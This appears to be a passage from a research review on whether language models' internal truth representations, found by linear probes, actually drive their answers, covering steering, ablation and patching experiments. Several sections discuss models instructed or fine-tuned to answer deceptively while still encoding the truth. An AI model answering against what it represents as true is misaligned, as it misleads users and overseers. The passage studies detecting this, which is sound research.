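A similar problem arises when researchers compare a probe with a model's output. In Ravulapalli and Chadha's counterexample, the label Z is 0 or 1, and the model gives the answer "0" a score of 0 and the answer "1" a score of Z − 2. The model always answers "0" because that score is always higher, even though the two scores contain as much information about Z as the model's final state does.

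The label can affect what this model writes if a program samples answers according to the model's probabilities. The program then produces "1" about 27% of the time when Z is 1 and about 12% of the time when Z is 0. The same hidden state has no effect on the text if the program always takes the most likely answer.

To find out whether the last step discards information, a researcher has to compare the state R with the scores S:

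I(Z; R | S) = H(Z | S) − H(Z | R).

The lost information is whatever the state contains about the label that the scores lack. In the counterexample, no information is lost. A researcher can look for such a loss by training one decoder on the state and another on the scores, then comparing their errors on the same trials. Comparing a probe with the model's chosen answer does not measure this loss.

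Ravulapalli and Chadha ran this comparison on Pythia-1.4B. Each prompt assigned tasks to six entities, continued with distracting text, and then asked for the task of one entity chosen at random. On 193 trials that the fully trained model got wrong, the two decoders did about equally well. Log loss was 0.007 lower for the decoder based on the scores than for the one based on the state, with a 95% interval from 0.179 lower to 0.162 higher.

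This is only weak evidence that the scores keep all the information. The decoders had 20 training examples per candidate and were tested on unfamiliar prompt wordings. The decoder of the state was right on 14.0% of the trials and the decoder of the scores on 18.1%. Picking one of the six listed tasks at random would be right on 16.7%.

In another set of trials, Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the probe's layer separately at each stage of training. The probe identified the correct task in 225 of the fully trained model's 272 errors, and in 78 of those 225, the model assigned the correct task a probability of at least one sixth. Early in training, at step 1,000, the probe was right on only 75 of 330 errors, and the model assigned the correct task that much probability in 11 of the 75. Later errors were therefore more often near misses. But in the other 147 late errors where the probe was right,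 the model assigned the correct task a probability below one sixth, so near misses don't explain most of the gap.

### Values that a model fails to report

Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, use the term *procedural hallucination* for a failure to report something the prompt itself determines. In one task, the prompt sets KEY1 to a word such as "apple" and KEY2 to another such as "banana", with filler after each, and then asks for the value of KEY1. In the other, the prompt gives one key several values in turn and asks for the first.

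The experiment included 800 trials of each condition on Qwen2.5-3B. A linear probe was trained on half of the trials, then tested on trials where the model answered with the wrong word from a set of about 50 candidates. Chance accuracy was about 2%.

| Task | Filler tokens per stretch | Model's accuracy on all trials | Final-layer probe's accuracy on wrong-word trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two keys | 256 | 20.0% | 73.9% |
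| Two keys | 512 | 0.0% | 39.0% |
| First value of one key | 256 | 6.9% | 35.4% |
| First value of one key | 512 | 0.0% | 12.4% |

Karim and colleagues conclude that the answer was present but the model did not use it. The probe clearly found something about the right word, even in the hardest condition. However, the two-key prompt always asks about KEY1, so the probe can do well in training by picking the first word regardless of the question. The hidden state might hold both words and some mark of their order, and the probe might make the selection that the model failed to make. Ravulapalli and Chadha avoid this problem by choosing the queried entity at random.

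Karim and colleagues also argue that a model provably fails to use available information if a probe's predictions carry more information about the answer than the model's own choice does. The counterexample with the scores 0 and Z − 2 limits what this proves, because information missing from the model's choice may still be in its scores. In a similar run with two keys and 256 filler tokens, the right word's score was on average 1.81 below that of the best wrong word. At that difference, the right word still gets about a sixth of the wrong word's probability.

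When Karim and colleagues repeated the correct pairing every 128 tokens, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy with 1,024 filler tokens rose from 0 to 399 out of 400. This shows that distance caused the failure. But the repetitions also bring the answer closer to the question, so the result doesn't show that the answer was available at the end of the original prompt.

### Stories that contradict common sense

In *Causal Tongue-Tie*, Ding and Zhang (2026) looked for a similar gap in questions about causes. They used 80 items whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. The correct answer to each item follows from the stated evidence. They trained a linear probe on items that agree with common sense, then applied it to these 80.

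On nine models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe was 96.9% to 100% accurate, while the models' own yes-or-no answers were 35.0% to 52.5% accurate. Ding and Zhang did not find that this gap closed in larger models. They also found a gap in a version of Qwen2.5-7B without instruction tuning.

The paper describes the models as reverting to common sense. A model that always did so would score close to 0%, because the story contradicts common sense every time. The models' accuracy was near 50%, which suggests something else is involved. Two of them answered "yes" to all 80 questions. For those two, at least part of the gap may come from a badly placed cut-off, as it did for the small Qwen model that judged every conclusion valid. When a model does follow common sense, its "wrong" answer is true outside the story, so the result is poor evidence that models write falsehoods about the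 world.

Accuracy depended heavily on the answer format. Qwen2.5-7B scored 26% when asked whether one thing caused another, but 99% when asked to choose between two arrows showing the direction of causation. The model can therefore output the correct direction when the question is asked differently, which is evidence that the probe detected information already in the model.

It is less certain what the probe detected. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that its labels partly coincided with the format of the question. When they trained a probe on one phrasing and applied it to another, its average accuracy was 67.2%, and for some pairs of phrasings it was at chance. They also built six kinds of item with more careful controls, on which the probe was 100% accurate with Qwen2.5-14B. But the model's yes-or-no answers to those items were all correct too, so the items support the probe but don't show a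 gap between what it detects and what the model answers.

### Explaining a probe's advantage

*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) and *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad et al., 2025) come closer to the question of truth because they use factual questions instead of stories or invented pairings. Ravulapalli and Chadha cite both as finding that researchers can decode answers from a model's hidden states even when its output doesn't contain them. They also cite Cheang and colleagues, who argue that some of these internal signals track whether a model is recalling knowledge, not whether its answer is true. If so, a model recalling a popular misconception could produce the same signal as one recalling a fact.

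A model can contain a correct answer that it doesn't give. Mallen and colleagues, whose work Ravulapalli and Chadha also describe, recovered correct answers from the middle layers of models fine-tuned to answer incorrectly. In a model that wasn't trained to contradict what it has stored, a probe may be more accurate than the model's own answers for more mundane reasons.

Liu, Casper and colleagues examined those reasons in 2023 in *Cognitive Dissonance*. They compared linear probes with the answers of two older models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of questions. For GPT-J, the results were:

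| Dataset | Model's answers | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes-or-no questions) | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| SciQ (science exam questions) | 84.1% | 88.6% |
| CREAK (true and false claims) | 50.4% | 71.0% |

In many cases, the probe's advantage came from better calibration on uncertain questions. The model confidently gave a wrong answer where the probe was nearly undecided but leaned the right way. On other questions, the model was confidently right and the probe was unsure. Averaging the model's and the probe's probabilities raised accuracy on SciQ to 90.5%, which wouldn't happen if the probe captured all the information the model used to answer.

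Cases where the probe was confidently right and the model confidently wrong were common only on CREAK. *Cognitive Dissonance* labels these "deception" but doesn't claim that the models intended to deceive. The model's accuracy on CREAK was at chance, and each dataset had only one prompt wording, so a better prompt might have removed many of these cases.

The probe also had the advantage of training on labelled examples. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs, its answers beat the probe on the original model by 6.9 points on SciQ and 4.0 points on CREAK, though the probe stayed ahead by 1.7 points on BoolQ. Much of the gap between the probe and the original model's answers may therefore reflect how well each method had learned the task.

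A probe can also succeed by reading the prompt's wording from the hidden state. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested probes on a task in which objects move between boxes. The probes recovered the boxes' original contents with 54% to 87% accuracy, but their contents after the moves with only 0% to 29% accuracy. A test that covered only unchanged boxes would have made the same probes appear to track the location of every object.

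These explanations predict different results. If the model represents the answer but doesn't use it, a probe should keep working when the wording changes, and the model may give the answer when asked differently. If the probe works out the answer itself from information in the model, it should fail when a new question requires selecting different parts of that information. If the model is uncertain, the right answer should often be its second choice. In a test where models tracked a variable through Python programs, the correct value was the second choice in 29% to 41% of the errors, and the probe never did better than the models' scores.

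No single explanation fits all of the studies. The results on the arrow questions support the view that Ding and Zhang's models represent an answer they don't use. In Karim and colleagues' task, the question is fixed, so the selection may happen in the probe rather than in the model. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, uncertainty accounts for much of the disagreement.

### Partial influence

One clear case of a model answering falsely while the true answer is decodable is enough to refute the claim that decodable truth always governs output. The models trained to answer incorrectly provide such cases. But these cases don't show whether truth has some influence on the output even when it doesn't decide the answer.

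A model's score for a word can combine several influences. After "The largest city in Australia is Sydney, and the capital is", the earlier mention of Sydney and the frequency of the name may raise the score for "Sydney", while the stored fact raises the score for "Canberra". If the first two influences outweigh the third, the model writes "Sydney", even though the fact made that word less likely. The model would also write "Sydney" without any influence from the fact, so the error alone doesn't show whether the fact had an effect.

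Ding and Zhang found a direction in Qwen2.5-7B's hidden state that appears to affect the model's predictions, but shifting the hidden state along it doesn't reliably change a "yes" to a "no". They compared the model's next-token predictions for pairs of commonsense questions with cause and effect swapped. Removing the direction from layer 27 reduced the difference between the paired predictions by 96%, while removing a random direction hardly changed it. Yet shifting the hidden state along the direction changed accuracy by at most 2.5 points on the 80 items that contradict common sense.

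Replacing the entire state at layer 27 with one from a matching commonsense item corrected 57% of 42 wrong answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because layer 27 is almost the last in this model. The replacement may simply have copied over the answer the model was about to give to the other question.

Ravulapalli and Chadha got a larger effect by pushing Pythia-1.4B's hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the one the probe had decoded. In the fully trained model, this corrected 174 of 271 errors, compared with 21 for a random push of the same size, and raised accuracy on all trials from 32.3% to 75.3%. At training step 8,000, when the model was right about a quarter of the time, a push towards the known correct answer fixed 239 of 298 errors. The later layers could therefore turn such a push into a correct answer long before the model usually produced one unaided.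 But the added vector was half as long as the hidden state, and the later layers may respond differently to a change that large than they do to the unedited state.

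## Testing whether generation uses the truth representation

To test whether a model uses a truth state, researchers change that state while the model runs and check whether the output changes as it should. They mainly use steering, ablation or patching.

### Steering, ablation and patching

Steering adds a vector to the hidden state:

h′ = h + αv.

Here v is the truth direction and α sets the size of the push. If generation is conditioned on truth, pushing the state of a false sentence towards "true" should make the model continue as if the sentence were true, and pushing a true sentence's state the other way should make it continue as if the sentence were false.

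Ablation removes the truth direction d, scaled to length 1, as in Roger's experiment on CCS:

h′ = h − (h · d) d.

If the model uses this direction to write accurately, it should make more errors when the direction is removed. But this formula can also shift the hidden state in an unintended way. Suppose h · d averages 9 for true statements and 5 for false ones. Setting it to 0 removes the difference between them, but it also puts every statement below the average for false statements. A safer version subtracts [(h − μ) · d] d, where μ is the average hidden state, which sets the value to the overall average of 7.

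Patching copies a hidden state from one run of the model, the source s, into another run, the target t, at the same layer and at a chosen position i:

h_t,i ← h_s,i.

Suppose the source prompt contains a true sentence and the target prompt a similar but false one. If the copied state determines how the model treats the sentence, the target's output should move towards the source's. Patching uses states that the model produced, but a whole state contains more than information about truth. A state copied from a sentence about Toronto may also contain information about Toronto. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) avoids this particular problem by patching between differently worded prompts about the same fact.

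All three interventions need controls, because any large change might disrupt the model. The usual control, a random vector of the same length, is weak. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the cosine between a random direction and any given direction is typically only about 1/64, and Ying and colleagues note that their data effectively varied along fewer than 100 of 8,192 dimensions. A change along a random direction may therefore have little effect because it mostly misses the directions in which hidden states normally vary. Directions for other properties that the model clearly encodes, such as topic or sentiment, are a stricter control.

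Researchers also need to check whether the edit affects fluency or performance on unrelated tasks. An edit that changes only the truth representation shouldn't affect the model's ability to put a sentence into the past tense. If the edited model writes garbled text, it will make more false claims whether or not it uses a truth representation.

### Making a model label false statements true

Marks and Tegmark first published their experiments in 2023. They used Meta's LLaMA-2 models, which are now old, and 12 datasets. Six contain simple statements built from templates: cities and their countries, translations of Spanish words, the negations of both, claims that one number is larger than another, and claims that one is smaller. Two more join statements about cities with "and" or "or". Three contain more varied claims from earlier research, including one set about companies. The last, *likely*,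 is the non-factual text, in which the final token is either the most likely continuation or the 100th most likely.

They began by patching LLaMA-2-13B to find where it might store a statement's truth value. Both prompts asked the model to label a statement as true or false. The source prompt's statement was that Toronto is in Canada, and the target prompt's was that Chicago is. Copying single states from the first run into the second raised the model's preference for "TRUE" when the states came from the city's name, the end of the statement, or the end of the prompt, where the model is about to answer. The states at the end of the statement are the best candidates for a truth representation, because they come after the whole claim but before the answer.

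Marks and Tegmark trained their probes on these states, using bare statements with no request for a label. The probes transferred better between datasets in the larger models and when the training data included opposites. Adding "smaller than" statements to "larger than" statements improved accuracy even on datasets unrelated to numbers. As with negated statements, the opposites probably cancel features that correlate with truth in one set of statements and with falsehood in the other.

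Probes with similar accuracy can point in different directions, so steering with them can have different effects. Suppose truth lies along (1, 0) and an unrelated feature lies along (0.6, 0.8). Logistic regression may learn the direction (0.8, −0.6), which classifies well because the unrelated feature doesn't affect its score. But adding that vector to a hidden state raises truth by 1.25 units and lowers the unrelated feature by 0.75. If the unrelated feature is equally common in true and false statements, the difference between their mean hidden states points along (1, 0), and adding it changes only truth.

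In the main intervention, the prompt gave labelled examples of Spanish translations, followed by an unlabelled one. For false statements, Marks and Tegmark added a truth direction to the states at the end of the statement. They scaled it so that, according to the probe, one addition would turn the average false statement into the average true one. For true statements, they subtracted it. They then measured

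D = P(TRUE) − P(FALSE),

and calculated the effect on false statements as

effect = (D_shifted − D_false) / (D_true − D_false).

An effect of 0 means the push changed nothing. An effect of 1 means the model labelled the shifted false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it labelled true ones. The calculation for true statements is the same with the roles reversed.

| Source of the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
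|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities and negations, difference of means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Cities and negations, logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Both number comparisons, difference of means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| *Likely* text, difference of means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The first row is strong evidence that these models use something like the truth direction when they label statements. The direction came from sentences about cities, yet it almost completely reversed the labels on Spanish translations.

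The last row makes it less certain that this direction represents truth. The direction from *likely* text, which contains no factual claims, had a larger effect on the smaller model than the direction from number comparisons. True translations also tend to be probable text, so a push towards "plausible" could produce the label "TRUE" on this dataset. Repeating the intervention on negated translations, where truth and probability usually conflict, would help separate the two.

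The measured output was always the word "TRUE" or "FALSE", so the experiment tested classification but not free writing, including any claims that the model writes itself.

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested whether representing one sentence as true or false affects how a model represents the truth of another. In LLaMA-2-13B, they pushed the representation of a premise towards "false" and used a probe for the same direction to estimate the probability that a related hypothesis was true. This probability fell by up to about ten percentage points for hypotheses that followed from the premise and rose for those that contradicted it. The model can't just have copied the push to the later sentence, because that would have moved both kinds of hypothesis the same way. The push might instead have damaged the representation of the premise, which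 would weaken its influence on both kinds. But pushes of the same length along different truth directions had effects of different sizes, so the direction mattered too. They again measured the outcome with a probe rather than in text the model generated.

### Steering written answers

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, evaluated whole written answers. They trained a separate probe on each attention head of LLaMA-7B, the original small LLaMA model. Attention heads are the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer. The data were 5,918 question-answer pairs from TruthfulQA. Many probes were no better than chance, but the best was 83.3% accurate on held-out pairs.

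"Inference-Time Intervention" reports a gap of 40 percentage points between the accuracy of probes and the accuracy of the model's answers on TruthfulQA, and interprets it as a gap between what the model "knows" and what it tells. This comparison exaggerates the amount of unused knowledge, because the probe only classifies a supplied answer, whereas the model has to produce its own. Wording cues in TruthfulQA may also help the probe.

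The intervention adds a fixed vector to the output of selected heads at every token of the answer:

x_{l+1} = x_l + Σ_h Q_h (a_h + α σ_h θ_h).

Here x_l is the hidden state entering layer l, a_h is the output of head h, and Q_h is the matrix that converts that output back into a change to the hidden state. The head's truth direction is θ_h, usually the difference between its mean outputs for true and false answers, and σ_h is the standard deviation of its output along that direction. Li and colleagues chose 48 heads and α = 15 for the unmodified LLaMA-7B.

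Fine-tuned models judged whether each written answer was true and whether it was informative. The main score is the product of the two rates, so a model can't score well by always declining to answer. Vicuna, like Alpaca, is a version of LLaMA tuned to follow instructions.

| Model | Truth × informativeness, before | After | True answers, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5% | 43.5% | 31.6% | 49.1% |
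| Alpaca | 32.5% | 65.1% | 32.7% | 66.6% |
| Vicuna | 51.5% | 74.0% | 55.6% | 88.6% |

These are large effects on text that the models wrote freely. They are better evidence about generation than a change in a true-or-false label, or than the Llama-3-8B steering experiment, which measured the first token of the answer.

Steering also reduced Vicuna's informativeness from about 93% to 84%, calculated by dividing the main score by the rate of true answers. Stronger steering made LLaMA-7B reply "I have no comment" more often, and beyond a certain strength it lowered the main score. LLaMA-7B's cross-entropy on ordinary web text rose from 2.16 to 2.48. In the usual natural-log units, this means that the steered model gave a typical next token about 27% less probability. Putting worked examples in the prompt raised the main score to 49.5%, more than steering achieved on its own.

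A random direction raised the main score only from 30.5% to 31.2%, compared with 42.3% for the truth directions under the same testing procedure. But this control was too weak, because the random pushes barely changed the model's predictions. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the predictions moved, was 0.02 for random directions and 0.27 for the truth directions. The size of each push depends on how much the head's output varies along the chosen direction. A fairer control would have used directions that changed the predictions about as much as the truth directions did.

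The added vector is the same for every question, so it can't supply the information about which answer is true. That information must come from elsewhere in the model, and the vector must change how the model uses it. The vector could do this by shifting a representation of truth, but it could also do it by shifting a representation of caution or of a reliable speaker, like the persona that Joshi and colleagues propose.

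Multiple-choice results suggest that some of the gain came from a change in the kind of answer the model writes. In the LLaMA-7B experiment in the table, steering raised the rate of true written answers by 17.5 points, but the share of questions on which the model gave the true option the highest probability rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. In the other experiments, this share rose by about 3 to 6 points. The same LLaMA-7B directions also improved scores on three other question sets by 1.5 to 4.7 points. Those tests compared the probabilities of fixed answers, so they don't show that the effect on written answers extends beyond TruthfulQA.

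### Later results on open-ended answers

More recent experiments with different models and methods have also improved open-ended answers on TruthfulQA. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) describes a method that raised the combined score of Llama-3-8B by about 17%. More than 96% of the model's answers remained informative, so declining to answer can't explain most of that gain.

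In *Beyond Forgetting* (2026), adding a truth vector raised average scores on open-ended questions by 5.3 points for the model Zephyr-7B and 12.7 points for Mistral-7B, while ablating it lowered them by 4.4 and 5.6 points. Changes in both directions are more informative than an improvement alone. However, the scores measured word overlap with reference answers, so a model could score higher by adopting the style of those answers. Adding the vector also lowered accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, though not on the general test MMLU, so its effect wasn't confined to misconceptions.

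*Steering When Necessary* (2025) points out that inference-time intervention applies the same strength to every answer, which may turn correct answers into wrong ones. It reports better results from a method that adjusts the strength and leaves correct answers alone. But a method that decides when to intervene adds information of its own, so an improvement in the text is weaker evidence that the model was already using a representation of truth.

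A truth direction can classify statements well without improving a model's answers when used for steering. Ying and colleagues steered models along the directions they had found for particular kinds of truth, which raised the models' confidence in correct answers relative to incorrect ones. Steering along the direction shared by all kinds slightly reduced performance, even though this direction classified statements across the widest range of subjects. The researchers suggest that models may encode the shared direction without using it to produce truthful output.

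### What a probe reads and what changes the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined which parts of a truth direction affect a model's answers. They gave factual statements to Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct and told it to answer deceptively with "True" or "False". Under this instruction, the general truth direction t_G from Bürger and colleagues still separated true from false statements at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.98.

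They divided the hidden state into smaller parts with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that approximates each hidden state as a sum of features from a large fixed set, in this case 16,384:

h ≈ Σ fᵢ dᵢ.

The vector dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and fᵢ is its activation, which is zero for most features on any one statement. Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features twice, first by how closely they aligned with the probe and then by how strongly a small change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though fewer than one would be expected by chance.

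They then removed different sets of features by subtracting fᵢdᵢ for each feature in the set, and counted how many answers changed.

| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features on both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

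All the outputs were still "True" or "False", so the model was still answering in the expected format. The random features are a weak control, because most of them would have been inactive anyway. But removing the features most aligned with the probe changed fewer answers than removing those on both lists, even though it took away a larger part of the hidden state. The effect therefore depended on which features the researchers removed, and not just on how much of the hidden state they removed.

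Removing the truth direction changed almost a fifth of the answers, so the direction does have a causal role, although the paper's title could suggest otherwise. The narrower finding is that the features within this direction that contribute most to the probe's weights aren't necessarily the ones that affect the output most.

The direction of the changes is harder to interpret. In a test on 800 statements, removing features on both lists changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and only 4 the other way, and the model's accuracy fell from 40.3% to 33.0%. If half of the statements were true, these figures imply that the share answered "True" fell from 79% to about 62% for true statements, and from 98% to about 96% for false ones. The gap between the two groups therefore grew from 19 to about 34 points, which means the model's answers depended more on truth after the researchers had removed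 supposed truth features.

One explanation is that on true statements these features favour the honest answer, so removing them lets the model follow the instruction to deceive. Another is that removing them lowered the score for "True" on every statement, and the answers to true statements changed first because they were closer to the boundary. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations and, like Marks and Tegmark's, it measured only classification.

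In a small study, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) trained a vision model to count black shapes, then patched hidden states between images with different numbers of shapes. In the final layers, a probe could read the total from the states at a shape's location with more than 90% accuracy, yet patching those states had no effect on the model's answer. In the middle layers, probes read the total from such states poorly, but patching one could change the answer from 1 to 2. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention collects information from these states in the middle layers and no longer uses them by the end. A researcher who intervenes only where a probe works best may therefore choose the wrong layer, although this study did not test representations of truth.

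### What an intervention can miss

Pushing a model's internal state may produce a state that the model never reaches by itself. Li and colleagues pushed the output of each selected head along the truth direction by at least 15 times its standard deviation. An ordinary sentence is very unlikely to produce such a value, so the resulting text may show how the later layers handle an extreme input rather than how they normally use truth. Marks and Tegmark chose a more natural size for each push, but they pushed the states in several layers. Each layer passes its state to the next, so the pushes accumulate, and their total could still exceed the normal difference between true and false statements.

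A truth direction may also encode tone or a tendency to refuse. This is a particular problem on TruthfulQA, where answers that make no claims count as truthful. *REAL* (2025), for example, instructs the judge to mark a pure refusal as truthful and to record informativeness separately. A direction that made a model refuse more often would raise its truthfulness score. Multiplying that score by informativeness penalises outright refusals, but it may not penalise a habit of contradicting the question, which TruthfulQA tends to reward. Testing the direction on questions whose assumptions are true would reveal this habit, because contradicting those questions should make the answers worse.

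A null result can also be misleading. Suppose either of two parts of a model is enough to supply the information that a statement is false. Removing one then has no effect, even if the model was using it, because the other compensates. Later layers may also recover the information from earlier tokens that the researcher left unchanged. Tiwari and colleagues cite work arguing that an intervention should be complete and selective, removing all the information about the property and leaving other information alone. They removed one direction at one layer, which changed 18% of answers. The other 82% may still have depended on truth, because the intervention may have been too small to change them or other components may have compensated.

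### A test of the whole claim

A convincing test would show that one truth state affects both classification and writing. The following design could test this on an open model such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. All the results are invented.

The researcher first finds a truth direction from statements about cities, numbers and chemical elements, with equal numbers of true and false statements and equal numbers of affirmative and negated ones. Half of the prompts begin by asking for truthful answers and half by asking for false ones, so that the direction can't represent the answer the prompt calls for instead of truth. *The Truth Was Never Gone* shows why this mix of prompts matters. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained to deceive, a probe fitted only on cases where the model should answer truthfully had an AUROC of 0.006 for truth in the deceptive cases. A probe fitted on both kinds of case reached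 1.000.

The researcher then applies the same direction to new statements about Spanish words. The direction should separate true statements from false ones, including negated sentences. Shifting the states along it should also change the model's labels when the prompt uses arbitrary letters for "true" and "false" and swaps them between trials. If either check fails, the researcher has not found a suitable state and can't continue the test.

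Next comes a writing task that doesn't ask about truth. One prompt states, "The Spanish word 'sopa' means 'key'", and asks for three sentences about someone who finds a sopa on the kitchen table. *Sopa* actually means "soup". Other prompts state the correct meaning, and across the whole set each English word appears equally often in true and false statements. Raters who don't know which edit the model received record whether each story uses the stated meaning. If S is the share of stories that do, then

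effect = (S_pushed − S_false) / (S_true − S_false).

Suppose 95% of stories use the stated meaning when it is true and 35% when it is false. Pushing the false statements towards "true" raises the second figure to 77%, which closes 42 of the 60 points between them, an effect of 0.7. If control directions raise it only to 38%, their effect is 0.05. This difference would be good evidence that the state affects writing. If stories use false meanings almost as often as true ones before any edit, the task can't detect an effect, and the researcher needs a different task.

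Patching can confirm the result without an artificial vector. The true statement "The Spanish word 'llave' means 'key'" and the false statement about *sopa* both end in "key". The researcher copies the model's state at the full stop of the true statement into the *sopa* run, then repeats this with a state from another false statement that ends in "key". If only the state from the true statement makes the model write about the *sopa* as a key, truth is a better explanation than the shared word.

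These stories test how the model uses a claim in the prompt. To test claims the model writes itself, the researcher asks it for short encyclopaedia entries, some accurate and some deliberately false. The researcher then replaces the model's value along the truth direction with the average value at every position, and checks that a newly trained probe can no longer separate true statements from false ones. If both kinds of writing rely on the truth state, false claims should become more common in the accurate entries and less common in the false ones. For example, the share of false claims might rise from 6% to 20% in the accurate entries and fall from 90% to 75% in the false ones. A direction that carried doubt or contradiction would be more likely to raise both shares or lower both.

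The controls are directions for sentiment, topic, refusal and text probability, scaled to change the model's predictions on ordinary text by about as much as the truth direction does. The researcher also measures fluency and tests how well the model puts sentences into the past tense under each edit.

| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| Labels, stories and entries all change as predicted, and the controls do little | Strong evidence for the whole claim in this model |
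| Labels change, but stories and entries change no more than with the controls | The model uses the state to classify; evidence against its use in writing |
| Labels and stories change, but entries don't | The model uses the truth of claims in the prompt, but may write its own claims by recall |
| The controls work as well as the truth direction | The effect isn't specific to truth |

The second result would count most strongly against the claim if it held at several layers and intervention strengths, and if patching whole states also left the stories unchanged. If the researcher tested only one direction at one layer, the model might still be using a representation of truth the researcher hadn't found.
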